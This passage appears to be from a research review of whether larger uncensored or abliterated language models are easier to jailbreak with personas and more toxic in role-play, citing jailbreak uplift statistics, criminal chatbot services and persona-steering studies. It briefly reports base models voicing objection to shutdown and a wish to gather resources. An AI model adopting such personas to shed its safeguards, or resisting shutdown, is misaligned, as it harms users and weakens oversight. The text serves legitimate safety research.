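The claim about uplift would be almost impossible to test by counting how many requests each model answers. To reliably tell a compliance rate of 97% from one of 99%, a tester would need more than 750 requests per model, and Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark has only 627. Using only requests that the models still refuse would avoid this problem, but those requests would be unusual, so the result might not apply to ordinary role-play.

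Models could still differ in how severe their answers are, but a benchmark like Tech Against Terrorism's would not detect this. According to CBS News, the organisation acknowledges in its report that its scores do not show whether anyone could use the answers. A larger model that gave more accurate answers would therefore get the same score as a smaller one that gave complete but mistaken answers. A larger model that played a villain more viciously would also score the same as a smaller one.

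The uncensored models that Sokhansanj tested, however, failed to comply with about a quarter of the requests in the first version of the study, which leaves room to measure whether a persona raises compliance. If a persona multiplied their odds of compliance by eight, roughly the effect jailbreak prompts had on the safety-trained models in Pal's study, their average compliance would rise from 74% to about 96%. Two hundred requests per model would be enough to detect a change that large.

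It is uncertain whether a persona would have a similar effect. Jailbreak prompts made almost no difference to Dolly, but that model had never learned to refuse, so many of its failures were probably poor answers, which a persona would not fix. An abliterated model with the same compliance rate may still refuse some requests because of its safety training. Personas could therefore have a noticeable effect on partly uncensored models and almost none on models that never learned to refuse.

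The two abliterated Qwen2.5 models, 14B and 32B, would be good candidates for testing this. A tester could give both models the same requests with and without a set of personas, then have people rate the responses for compliance and cruelty. The range of sizes is narrow, but the test would measure level, uplift and severity in the same pair of uncensored models, which no existing study has done.

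## How uncensored models are used for role-play

Erotic role-play is one of the main uses that people advertise for uncensored models. The models used for it have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the most popular one in a survey of web applications has 13 billion. But studies of real use don't show whether larger models are easier to jailbreak or more toxic in role-play, because people choose a model's size for reasons that also affect what they do with it.

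### How many uncensored models exist

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. They could not test all of the roughly 700,000 language models on the site, because each takes at least ten minutes to install, and installing them one after another would take more than 13 years.

The researchers relied instead on where each model came from. A model's page often names the models its maker started from and the data used to train it. The researchers collected 17,104 candidate models, mostly by searching for words like "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), and linked each one to its parent models and training data. They then labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, and trained a classifier to judge a model partly by the models it was linked to. In tests on labelled models, about 99% of those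 classified as uncensored had that label.

The paper's definition of an uncensored model covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had any, so the download figures are misleading. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million. Ten models account for nearly half of that, and nine of them are general-purpose or coding models, led by the base Mistral 7B with almost 20 million. The exception is Pygmalion-6B, a role-play model with about 3 million.

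Other counts use other definitions:

| Date | Count on Hugging Face | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Abliterated models, according to WXXI News |
| July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including base models and compressed copies (Lin and colleagues) |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching keywords such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*) |
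| March 2026 | 12,360 | Uncensored models, copies, merges and related datasets since January 2024 (10a Labs) |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models, according to WXXI News |
| September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News |

Only the two counts of abliterated models are directly comparable, and they show a tenfold rise. Comparing 600 with 29,000 would greatly exaggerate the growth, because the 29,000 figure covers every method of uncensoring and relies on how people advertise their models.

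Still, production sped up after a tool that automates abliteration came out in late 2025. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month before the release and about 338 a month afterwards. A single language model sorted the repositories for these counts, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement.

### Copies, sizes and hardware

Most of these repositories are copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. There are 2.4 copies per original on average, but copying is very uneven. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals. Any count of repositories, including a count by model size, therefore includes popular models many times.

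*Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives a distribution of model sizes, which Lin and colleagues do not. About 1,750 of its 8,608 repositories hold models with roughly 8.1 billion parameters, with smaller peaks near 3 and 13 billion. An 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, roughly the memory of a good consumer graphics card.

Memory limits also make large models rarer on home computers. A 70B model needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, which is still more than most consumer graphics cards have. People who run a larger model at home therefore often run a more heavily compressed one, so comparing their experiences with those of people who run smaller models would mix the effects of size and compression. Compression may not affect compliance much. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models gave replies without refusal phrases to 68%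 of harmful questions, compared with 72% for the original models. But those tests don't show whether compression makes a model worse at staying in character.

Downloads by model size would be more informative than repositories by model size, but no reliable figures seem to exist. The discussion in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* attributes 89.9% of downloads to 8B models at full or nearly full precision, but that percentage matches the share for all repositories without a compression label, regardless of model size.

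### Role-play applications

How common role-play appears depends on where researchers look:

| Where | Advertised or classified as NSFW role-play | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored models on Hugging Face (Lin and colleagues) | 3,446 of 11,598 | 30% |
| Web applications using uncensored models (Lin and colleagues) | 37 of 52 | 71% |
| Applications on GitHub (Lin and colleagues) | 11 of 229 | 5% |
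| Applications on GitHub (10a Labs) | 76 of 1,643 | 5% |

The researchers found some of the web applications in two directories of sexual chatbots, which raises that share. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary users do. The 30% comes from keywords in the models' descriptions, and the researchers also used "NSFW" as one of their search terms to find the models. None of these figures measures how much time people spend on role-play.

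Lin and colleagues checked settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to find out which models the web applications used. A 13B model called MythoMax appeared in 18 of the 52 applications, a 70B model in ten and an uncensored version of Mixtral 8x7B in six. These models are larger than the typical uncensored model on Hugging Face, probably because companies can rent servers that their customers could not afford to run at home.

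Developers also tend to choose models made for the kind of service they offer. The researchers count erotic role-play services as malicious, and in 85% of the malicious services on these sites, the model's advertised purpose matched the service. MythoMax may therefore be popular more because it suits role-play than because of its size.

Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, shows how differences in model size can coincide with differences between users. Two of its models were Dolphin versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Subscriptions cost from $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and the more expensive ones gave access to more powerful models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1. Users of the larger models therefore paid more, and may also have used the service more or wanted different things from it. The larger models had also been trained differently.

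The characters these services offer also affect what they produce. Lin and colleagues found that 78% of the web applications for erotic role-play included character prompts that people could use for simulated child sexual abuse. This is serious evidence of harm, but it concerns what users and operators put into the applications and doesn't measure how models of different sizes respond.

### Harmful output from these models

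Lin and colleagues also asked 84 uncensored and 22 safety-trained models 55 harmful questions each, without personas. The uncensored models gave replies containing none of 227 refusal phrases 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the safety-trained models. Among the uncensored models, the rate was 78% for those trained on uncensored data, 68% for abliterated models and 66% for merges.

The researchers did not break the results down by size, but they gave individual rates of 47%, 58% and 93% for three 7B uncensored models, another case of wide variation among models of the same size.

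The answer rates may be too low. For questions about hate, insults and violence, only 53% of the uncensored models' replies counted as answers, yet their average harm score was about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the other 47% had been refusals with a score of 1, the average could not have exceeded 3.1. Either the phrase search misclassified harmful replies as refusals, or the average leaves refusals out.

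The training data of uncensored models can differ greatly in toxicity. The researchers also had GPT-4o label 500 replies from each of several datasets as toxic or harmless. The samples from two datasets they had classified as toxic contained an average of 376 toxic replies, while the sample from a dataset whose makers had only removed refusals and moralising contained two. Both kinds of data can produce an uncensored model, but a model trained on the toxic kind has far more toxic text to imitate. Some of the toxic datasets came from role-play forums and chatbot services, so this difference probably matters for role-play models too.

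The most relevant test for toxicity in character used HitlerGPT, a very small version of Pythia (410 million parameters) that its maker fine-tuned on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. Lin and colleagues gave it 192 prompts about Hitler and racist hatred. It replied to 94% of them without a refusal phrase, and two judges gave it harm scores of 3.9 and 3.7. Two safety-trained models refused more than 90% of the same prompts.

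The low refusal rate is unsurprising, since Pythia is a base model and wasn't trained to refuse. The harm scores are more informative because they show that a model far smaller than 8B can write hateful text in character after suitable training. Size could still matter, though. A 12B Pythia trained on the same texts might have written something worse, and Jain and colleagues' results for the untuned Pythia models suggest that it would be at least slightly more toxic. The test also used a character trained into the weights, which may not work like one described in a prompt.

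### A role-play model behind criminal services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious services and projects from 2023 that ran on language models. It identifies Pygmalion-13B, a larger relative of the 6B role-play model, as one of the uncensored models criminals used to run such services, but it did not measure the effect of model size.

The services that did best seem to have used commercial models from OpenAI. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT wrote malicious code that compiled and evaded antivirus programs. DarkGPT claimed to run on OpenAI's Davinci-003, and EscapeGPT's network traffic contained a reference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, though neither clue was conclusive. WolfGPT, whose source code used Davinci-002, wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, but they are probably larger than Pygmalion-13B.

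These results concern competence, since writing code that compiles requires programming skill and Pygmalion's makers trained it for conversation in character. If a 13B model attempted 95% of requests for malicious code and 30% of its attempts worked, it would produce working code for about 29% of requests. A larger model that attempted only 60% of requests, but whose attempts worked 80% of the time, would produce working code for 48%, even though it refused far more often.

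The traffic from EscapeGPT also contained a label for a jailbreak, so the model behind it probably still refused some requests. Its operator may have thought it worth the effort to jailbreak the model because its answers were better. Criminals' preference for a larger model is therefore weak evidence that it is easier to jailbreak.

### Why popularity and reported harm do not isolate size

People's choice of model depends partly on their hardware and the kind of role-play they want. Someone with an ordinary laptop may have to use a 3B or 8B model, while someone who wants long, coherent scenes may pay for a 70B one. Convenience also matters. Dolphin models power 30% of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because Ollama, a program for running models locally, lets people install them with a single command.

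These choices can make either size look worse. Suppose people have a million role-play conversations with an 8B model and 1% turn vicious, while they have 50,000 with a 70B model and 3% turn vicious. The small model would have 10,000 vicious conversations and the large one 1,500, although the large model's rate is three times as high. That higher rate wouldn't prove that size is the cause. If people who like brutal stories are more willing to pay for a large model, its conversations would turn vicious more often even if both models responded identically to the same prompts.

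Researchers also cannot see most of the conversations. WXXI News points out that people run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developers cannot monitor them. Usage data from hosting services do not include this activity. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes this objection to a report based on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many hosted models. OpenRouter's data are especially unhelpful for studying uncensored models, since *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models on the service in October 2025.

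Download counts, by contrast, include models that people run at home, but they don't show how many people use a model. One person may download the same model several times, and a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Even an exact count of users would only show which model sizes people prefer. It wouldn't show how those models respond to a persona.

A company that hosts uncensored models could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning consenting users to an 8B or a 70B model from one family, with the same uncensoring method and the same characters. The first replies would show the effect of size most clearly, because later in a conversation users react to what the model has written. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

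## Why scale might raise or lower susceptibility to personas

A persona might affect a larger model more because the model follows instructions better, has learned about more characters and writes more fluently. It might affect a larger model less because the model recognises harmful requests better and learns more from safety training. Uncensoring should remove most of these protections while leaving the other abilities mostly intact, so it is plausible that larger uncensored models are easier to jailbreak and more toxic in role-play. But few of the experiments behind these explanations compare models of different sizes, and there is some evidence that a model without safety training reacts less to each sentence of a persona.

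### Following instructions and playing the part

A persona is an instruction, so a model that follows instructions better should play its character more faithfully. It should therefore answer more harmful requests when playing a character who ignores all rules, and write crueller text when playing a cruel one. Safety training makes a model resist such characters. An uncensored model has little of this resistance, so if larger models are better at role-play, the difference should be clearest among uncensored models.

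Very small models seem to lack this ability. Most of the smallest models in the survey by Wang and colleagues answered fewer harmful questions when the questions were placed inside a jailbreak prompt, probably because the models could not follow the prompt. This could explain a difference between a 1B and an 8B model, but it is less likely to explain one between 8B and 70B, since an 8B model can usually follow a page of instructions about a character.

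*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang et al., 2025) tests how faithfully leading chatbots play good and bad characters. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 fictional characters in four equal groups: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The chatbot gets a description of the character and the scene, then continues the story. Another language model lists everything that doesn't fit the character and gives each lapse a penalty of 1 to 5. The score starts at 5 and drops by half a point for each penalty point, with a small extra deduction for the worst lapse and a small bonus for longer dialogues.

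Models scored an average of 3.21 when playing paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, because it discourages the villainous traits on which models lost the most points, such as hypocrisy and deceit. Rarity doesn't explain the drop well, since egoists were more common than paragons in the collection the characters came from. But scheming characters may be harder to write, and the benchmark included no uncensored models for comparison. If safety training is the cause, uncensoring a model should narrow the gap between its scores for paragons and villains.

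Models with greater general ability were not better at playing villains. Across the 18 entries in the villain ranking, scores had a rank correlation of −0.02 with scores on Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Training seems to matter much more. DeepSeek-V3, R1 and V3.1 all have 671 billion parameters, yet they scored 2.41, 2.62 and 2.71 on villains, and V3.1 reached 2.82 when it reasoned before answering. These scores span 0.41 points, compared with 0.63 for the whole ranking. The benchmark did not compare different sizes within a model family, so larger size could still help as well.

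Better role-play may not mean higher toxicity scores. In one scene, two cunning rulers try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6, which ranked first on villains, wrote a tense exchange of subtle provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats. The judge penalised Claude twice as heavily, but a toxicity classifier would probably rate Claude's version as more toxic. Models did much better with some openly violent characters, such as Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*. If larger uncensored models play villains more faithfully, they may score as more toxic than smaller models when the villain is openly violent and less toxic when the villain is outwardly polite.

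### Matching the tone and knowing more characters

A model that predicts text better should also match the tone of its prompt more closely. In DeepMind's Gopher family of base models, larger models continued toxic openings with more toxic text than smaller ones did, though the effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Closer matching should widen the spread between characters rather than raise toxicity in general. A larger model would write a kinder nurse and a nastier bully, and a study that averages over many personas could miss both changes. Safety training should reduce the spread by making the bully less toxic, so the spread should be widest in uncensored models.

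Larger models may also have more characters to draw on. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as holding many possible characters at once. They compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions who never chooses an object. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, so if the user asks the model to reveal the object a second time, it may name a different one. Similarly, each line of dialogue rules out characters who would not have said it, and the reply comes from those that remain. The characters come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and news stories in the training text.

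Shanahan and colleagues do not discuss model size, but larger models generally retain more of their training text, so they should have learned about more characters, and in more detail. The difference should be greatest for obscure characters. An 8B model has surely learned the generic thug, who is common in fiction, but it may have retained little more than the name of a minor villain from a long fantasy series. In the 2023 persona experiment with ChatGPT, the toxicity of each persona varied with what a related model had learned about that person. Fine-tuning can also teach a small model a character directly, as it did for HitlerGPT, which has only 410 million parameters.

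*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) contains the best evidence that size changes how models role-play. An influence function estimates how much more or less likely a reply would become if a given text were added to the training data. The researchers used it to find the training texts that most affected a set of replies from base models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

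In one of these replies, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. The most influential texts for the 52B model were largely science fiction in which a machine behaves like a living thing, though one described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The most influential texts for the 810M model only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. In another reply, the assistant said it wanted to gather resources and defend itself against hostile humans. The most influential text for the 810M model was about a Minecraft server where players do much the same, while the one for the 52B model discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines.

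This difference matters for personas because a model that connects texts by theme can respond to a bare description like "You are a ruthless warlord" by drawing on passages about warlords throughout its training text. A model that connects texts by their words gets little from so short a description. Grosse and colleagues conclude that models role-play mainly by imitating examples and descriptions of similar behaviour, and that the largest model does so at a fairly abstract level. That would apply to uncensored models too, since the researchers computed the influences using base models, before any safety training.

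However, they examined only three replies of this kind and compared only the smallest and largest models on them, so much of the change could have happened below 8 billion parameters. A separate test that also included models with 6.4 and 22 billion parameters measured how much English training texts influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown dialogue and of a simple factual statement. This influence grew gradually with size, so models may keep getting better at abstraction beyond 8 billion parameters. The method is also approximate, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the training data.

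### Gaps in safety training and more competent writing

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that safety training covers fewer situations than the training that gives a model its abilities. A larger model can handle more languages, styles and formats, so there are more ways for a harmful request to fall outside its safety training. A request that only makes sense within a long, complicated plot could be one example. This would make larger safety-trained models, and partly uncensored ones, easier to jailbreak, but it doesn't apply to a model that no longer refuses any requests. The contrary findings on size in safety-trained families suggest that other differences often outweigh this effect, if it exists.

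A larger model's answers may also be more harmful because they are better written. If two models both agree to write a threatening letter, a careful judge should give the more coherent and frightening letter a higher harm score. This explanation should hold for both kinds of model, and it is especially relevant to uncensored ones because it does not depend on refusals. Writing quality affects how harmful the answers are more than how often the model complies.

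Poor writing probably kept down the toxicity scores of the smallest Gopher model, so competence can matter a lot. But judges that count gibberish as a success raise the scores of small models. Any effect of writing quality is also probably much smaller between 8B and 70B than among the smallest models.

### Recognising harm and learning to refuse

A larger model should be better at recognizing that a story is a pretext for a harmful request, and it may also learn more from the same safety training. In a safety-trained model, both should lower the success rate of jailbreaks. If larger models mainly learn to refuse more reliably, harmful requests should succeed less often, whether plain or disguised. If they mainly get better at recognizing pretexts, the uplift from a jailbreak over the plain request should shrink too.

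Pal's results fit better learning more closely than better recognition, because compliance fell with size while the uplift barely changed. But the larger models may also have had more safety training, so size may not explain even this pattern. Anthropic's 2022 tests also suggest better learning, since larger models were harder to attack only when they had safety training.

Neither ability should do much to protect an uncensored model. The model may still recognise a request as harmful, but this no longer leads it to refuse. Recognising harm might even improve the role-play, since a model has to distinguish cruel remarks from harmless ones to write a convincing bully.

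The table sets out what each explanation predicts as models get larger.

| Explanation | Safety-trained models | Uncensored models |
|---|---|---|
| Better instruction-following | Play characters more faithfully unless they refuse | Play characters more faithfully |
| Closer matching of tone | Slightly wider spread between kind and cruel characters | Wider spread between kind and cruel characters |
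| More characters learned | More detail, which refusals may hide | More detail, mainly for obscure characters |
| Abilities that safety training misses | Easier to jailbreak | No effect unless some refusals remain |
| More competent writing | More harmful answers when they comply | More harmful answers at the same compliance rate |
| Better recognition of harm | Smaller uplift from jailbreaks | Little effect |
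| Better uptake of safety training | Lower compliance | Little effect, unless larger models keep more refusals |

If these predictions are right, uncensoring removes both reasons for larger models to be less susceptible and only one reason for them to be more susceptible. But the table is based on the assumption that uncensoring removes only refusals, which may be wrong.

### A model as a mixture of characters

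Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The ill-behaved component starts with a certain share of the mixture, called its prior. Each sentence of the prompt then shifts the balance towards whichever component was more likely to write it. This is Bayes' rule, which takes its simplest form in odds:

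posterior odds = prior odds × evidence in the prompt.

Suppose the ill-behaved component has a prior of 0.001 (odds of 1 to 999) and is ten times as likely as the other component to produce each sentence of a villain's persona. Three such sentences multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, which makes them 1,000 to 999. The reply then has about a 50% chance of coming from the ill-behaved component. The table shows this chance for other invented values.

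| Prior | Evidence per sentence | No persona | One sentence | Two sentences | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | ×10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.001 | ×30 | 0.1% | 3% | 47% | 96% |
| 0.1 | ×10 | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1 | ×30 | 10% | 77% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Each sentence might give a larger model more evidence, because it should be better at telling from a few words what kind of person is speaking. Uncensoring might raise the prior, because it makes the behaviour that safety training suppressed more common. Further training on villains' dialogue should raise it too. If so, a large uncensored model would resemble the last row and a small safety-trained one the first. A large safety-trained model is harder to place, because it could learn more from safety training and so have a lower prior.

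The account can also be tested by measuring uplift. A sentence that multiplies the odds by 10 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, whatever the prior. If uncensoring changed only the prior, the same persona would raise the log-odds by the same amount before and after uncensoring.

In these terms, Pal's larger models had lower priors than the smaller ones but about the same evidence per prompt. That doesn't fit the idea that scale gives each sentence more weight as evidence, at least for safety-trained models and ready-made jailbreaks.

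Jailbreak prompts barely moved the log-odds of Dolly, which had never learned to refuse. This counts against the idea that uncensoring changes only the prior. An experiment by Wolf and colleagues suggests one possible reason for the small effect. They trained a copy of Llama 2-Chat 13B to display an undesirable behaviour, such as being disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences the copy had written. After about three sentences, the original behaved much like the copy. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

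When they repeated the experiment with a base model, the evidence per sentence, measured on a logarithmic scale, was only about a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from the model's normal behaviour, so a prompt can pick it out more easily.

If each sentence of a persona provides a fifth as much evidence on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the odds of an ill-behaved reply by about 1.6 instead of 10. Suppose an uncensored model has this weaker factor and a prior of 10%. After three sentences, its chance of an ill-behaved reply is 31%, while the safety-trained model in the first row has gone from 0.1% to 50%. A persona would then have a much smaller effect on the uncensored model, even though that model is a hundred times as likely to misbehave without one.

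An abliterated model may not behave like a base model, however, because abliteration leaves most of the other training in place. The effect of each sentence in a persona prompt may therefore stay closer to that on the safety-trained original. Each sentence should have less effect on a model that never had safety training, such as Dolly. Personas would then affect abliterated models more than models that were never trained to refuse, and researchers who grouped both as "uncensored" could mistake this difference for an effect of size.

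The priors and factors in these examples are assumptions. Wolf and colleagues fitted far more extreme values for Llama models. Their priors lie between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and a single sentence multiplies the odds by a factor of about 150 to almost 500 million. The small priors and large factors largely cancel out, so a few sentences are still enough. They used specially trained copies of the model as components, because nobody can extract a model's real components, if it has any. Their main experiments used only one model size. They also prompted the model with sentences that the ill-behaved copy had written, which give stronger evidence than a neutral description of a villain would.

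The mixture account also suggests that an effect of size is more likely to appear in long conversations. The model's own replies become part of the prompt, so a polite refusal makes later good behaviour more likely. Wolf and colleagues show that a user therefore has to write more to misalign a model over a conversation than in a single prompt. An uncensored model is more likely to reply in character, and each such reply adds evidence for the persona.

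The effect of a small difference in evidence can then grow with each sentence. With a prior of 0.1, a factor of 1.6 per sentence gives a chance of 15% after one sentence and 54% after five, while a factor of 2 gives 18% and 78%. If the larger of two uncensored models had the higher factor, a test with one-line personas could easily miss the difference.

### Persona directions inside models

Researchers have recently looked for characters in models' internal activity. They record a model's average activity while it plays a character and subtract its average activity when it does not, which gives a direction for that character. Adding this direction to the activity as the model writes, a technique called steering, pushes the model towards the character.

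In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were close to it, while characters like bards and ghosts were far from it. They then tested 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions were asked without a persona. The personas multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by at least 40 in each model, a much stronger effect than in Pal's test, which mixed role-play with other kinds of jailbreak.

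Steering the models towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The models rarely refused, and in most cases gave a harmless answer instead. When Llama 3.3 70B played an eco-extremist and was asked to suggest ways to disrupt businesses, it recommended vandalism without steering and boycotts with it. The assistant character therefore involves more than a habit of refusing. An abliterated model may keep much of that character, so a persona could still affect the model by moving it away from that character, even if the model rarely refuses. Lu and colleagues did not test any abliterated models.

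The range of characters also seems to exist before safety training. The researchers ran the instruction-trained Gemma model's replies through its base version and found nearly the same main directions. Uncensoring is therefore unlikely to remove the characters that a persona relies on.

A model can move away from its assistant persona without becoming harmful. In an experiment with Qwen 3 32B, the model first played a role and then received an unrelated harmful question. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). A larger model that adopts other characters more easily could therefore give more harmful answers when it plays villains but not when it plays other characters.

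Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the three models, was the most likely to take on a new identity when the researchers steered it away from its assistant persona. This fits the claim, but the three models come from different developers and took on different kinds of identity. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, while Qwen often claimed to be a person with a birthplace and years of experience. Differences in training could explain Llama's result just as well as its size.

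Another comparison, however, found a smaller steering effect in the larger model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) looked for steering directions for 53 traits in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They classed 19 as general traits, such as angry, sarcastic and evil. Steering raised the expression of general traits by an average of 21 points out of 100 in the 8B model and 11 in the 20B model, partly because the 20B model already showed more of them without steering. These models also come from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

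Refusals can hide a model's ability to play a character. To find the direction for the trait "evil", the researchers needed examples of the model being evil. Qwen3-8B produced them, but gpt-oss-20b refused. The researchers then took the direction from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b and added it to the original, which recovered the evil behaviour, although some refusals remained in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The safety-trained model could evidently play the character, so a test that only prompts such a model may underestimate how well it could play a villain once someone has uncensored it.

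These methods could test the effect of size more directly. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3 8B and Lu and colleagues used Qwen3 32B, but with different characters and measures. Researchers could give both sizes the same personas before and after abliteration, measure how far each persona moves the model from its default assistant, and check whether the replies become more harmful by the same amount.
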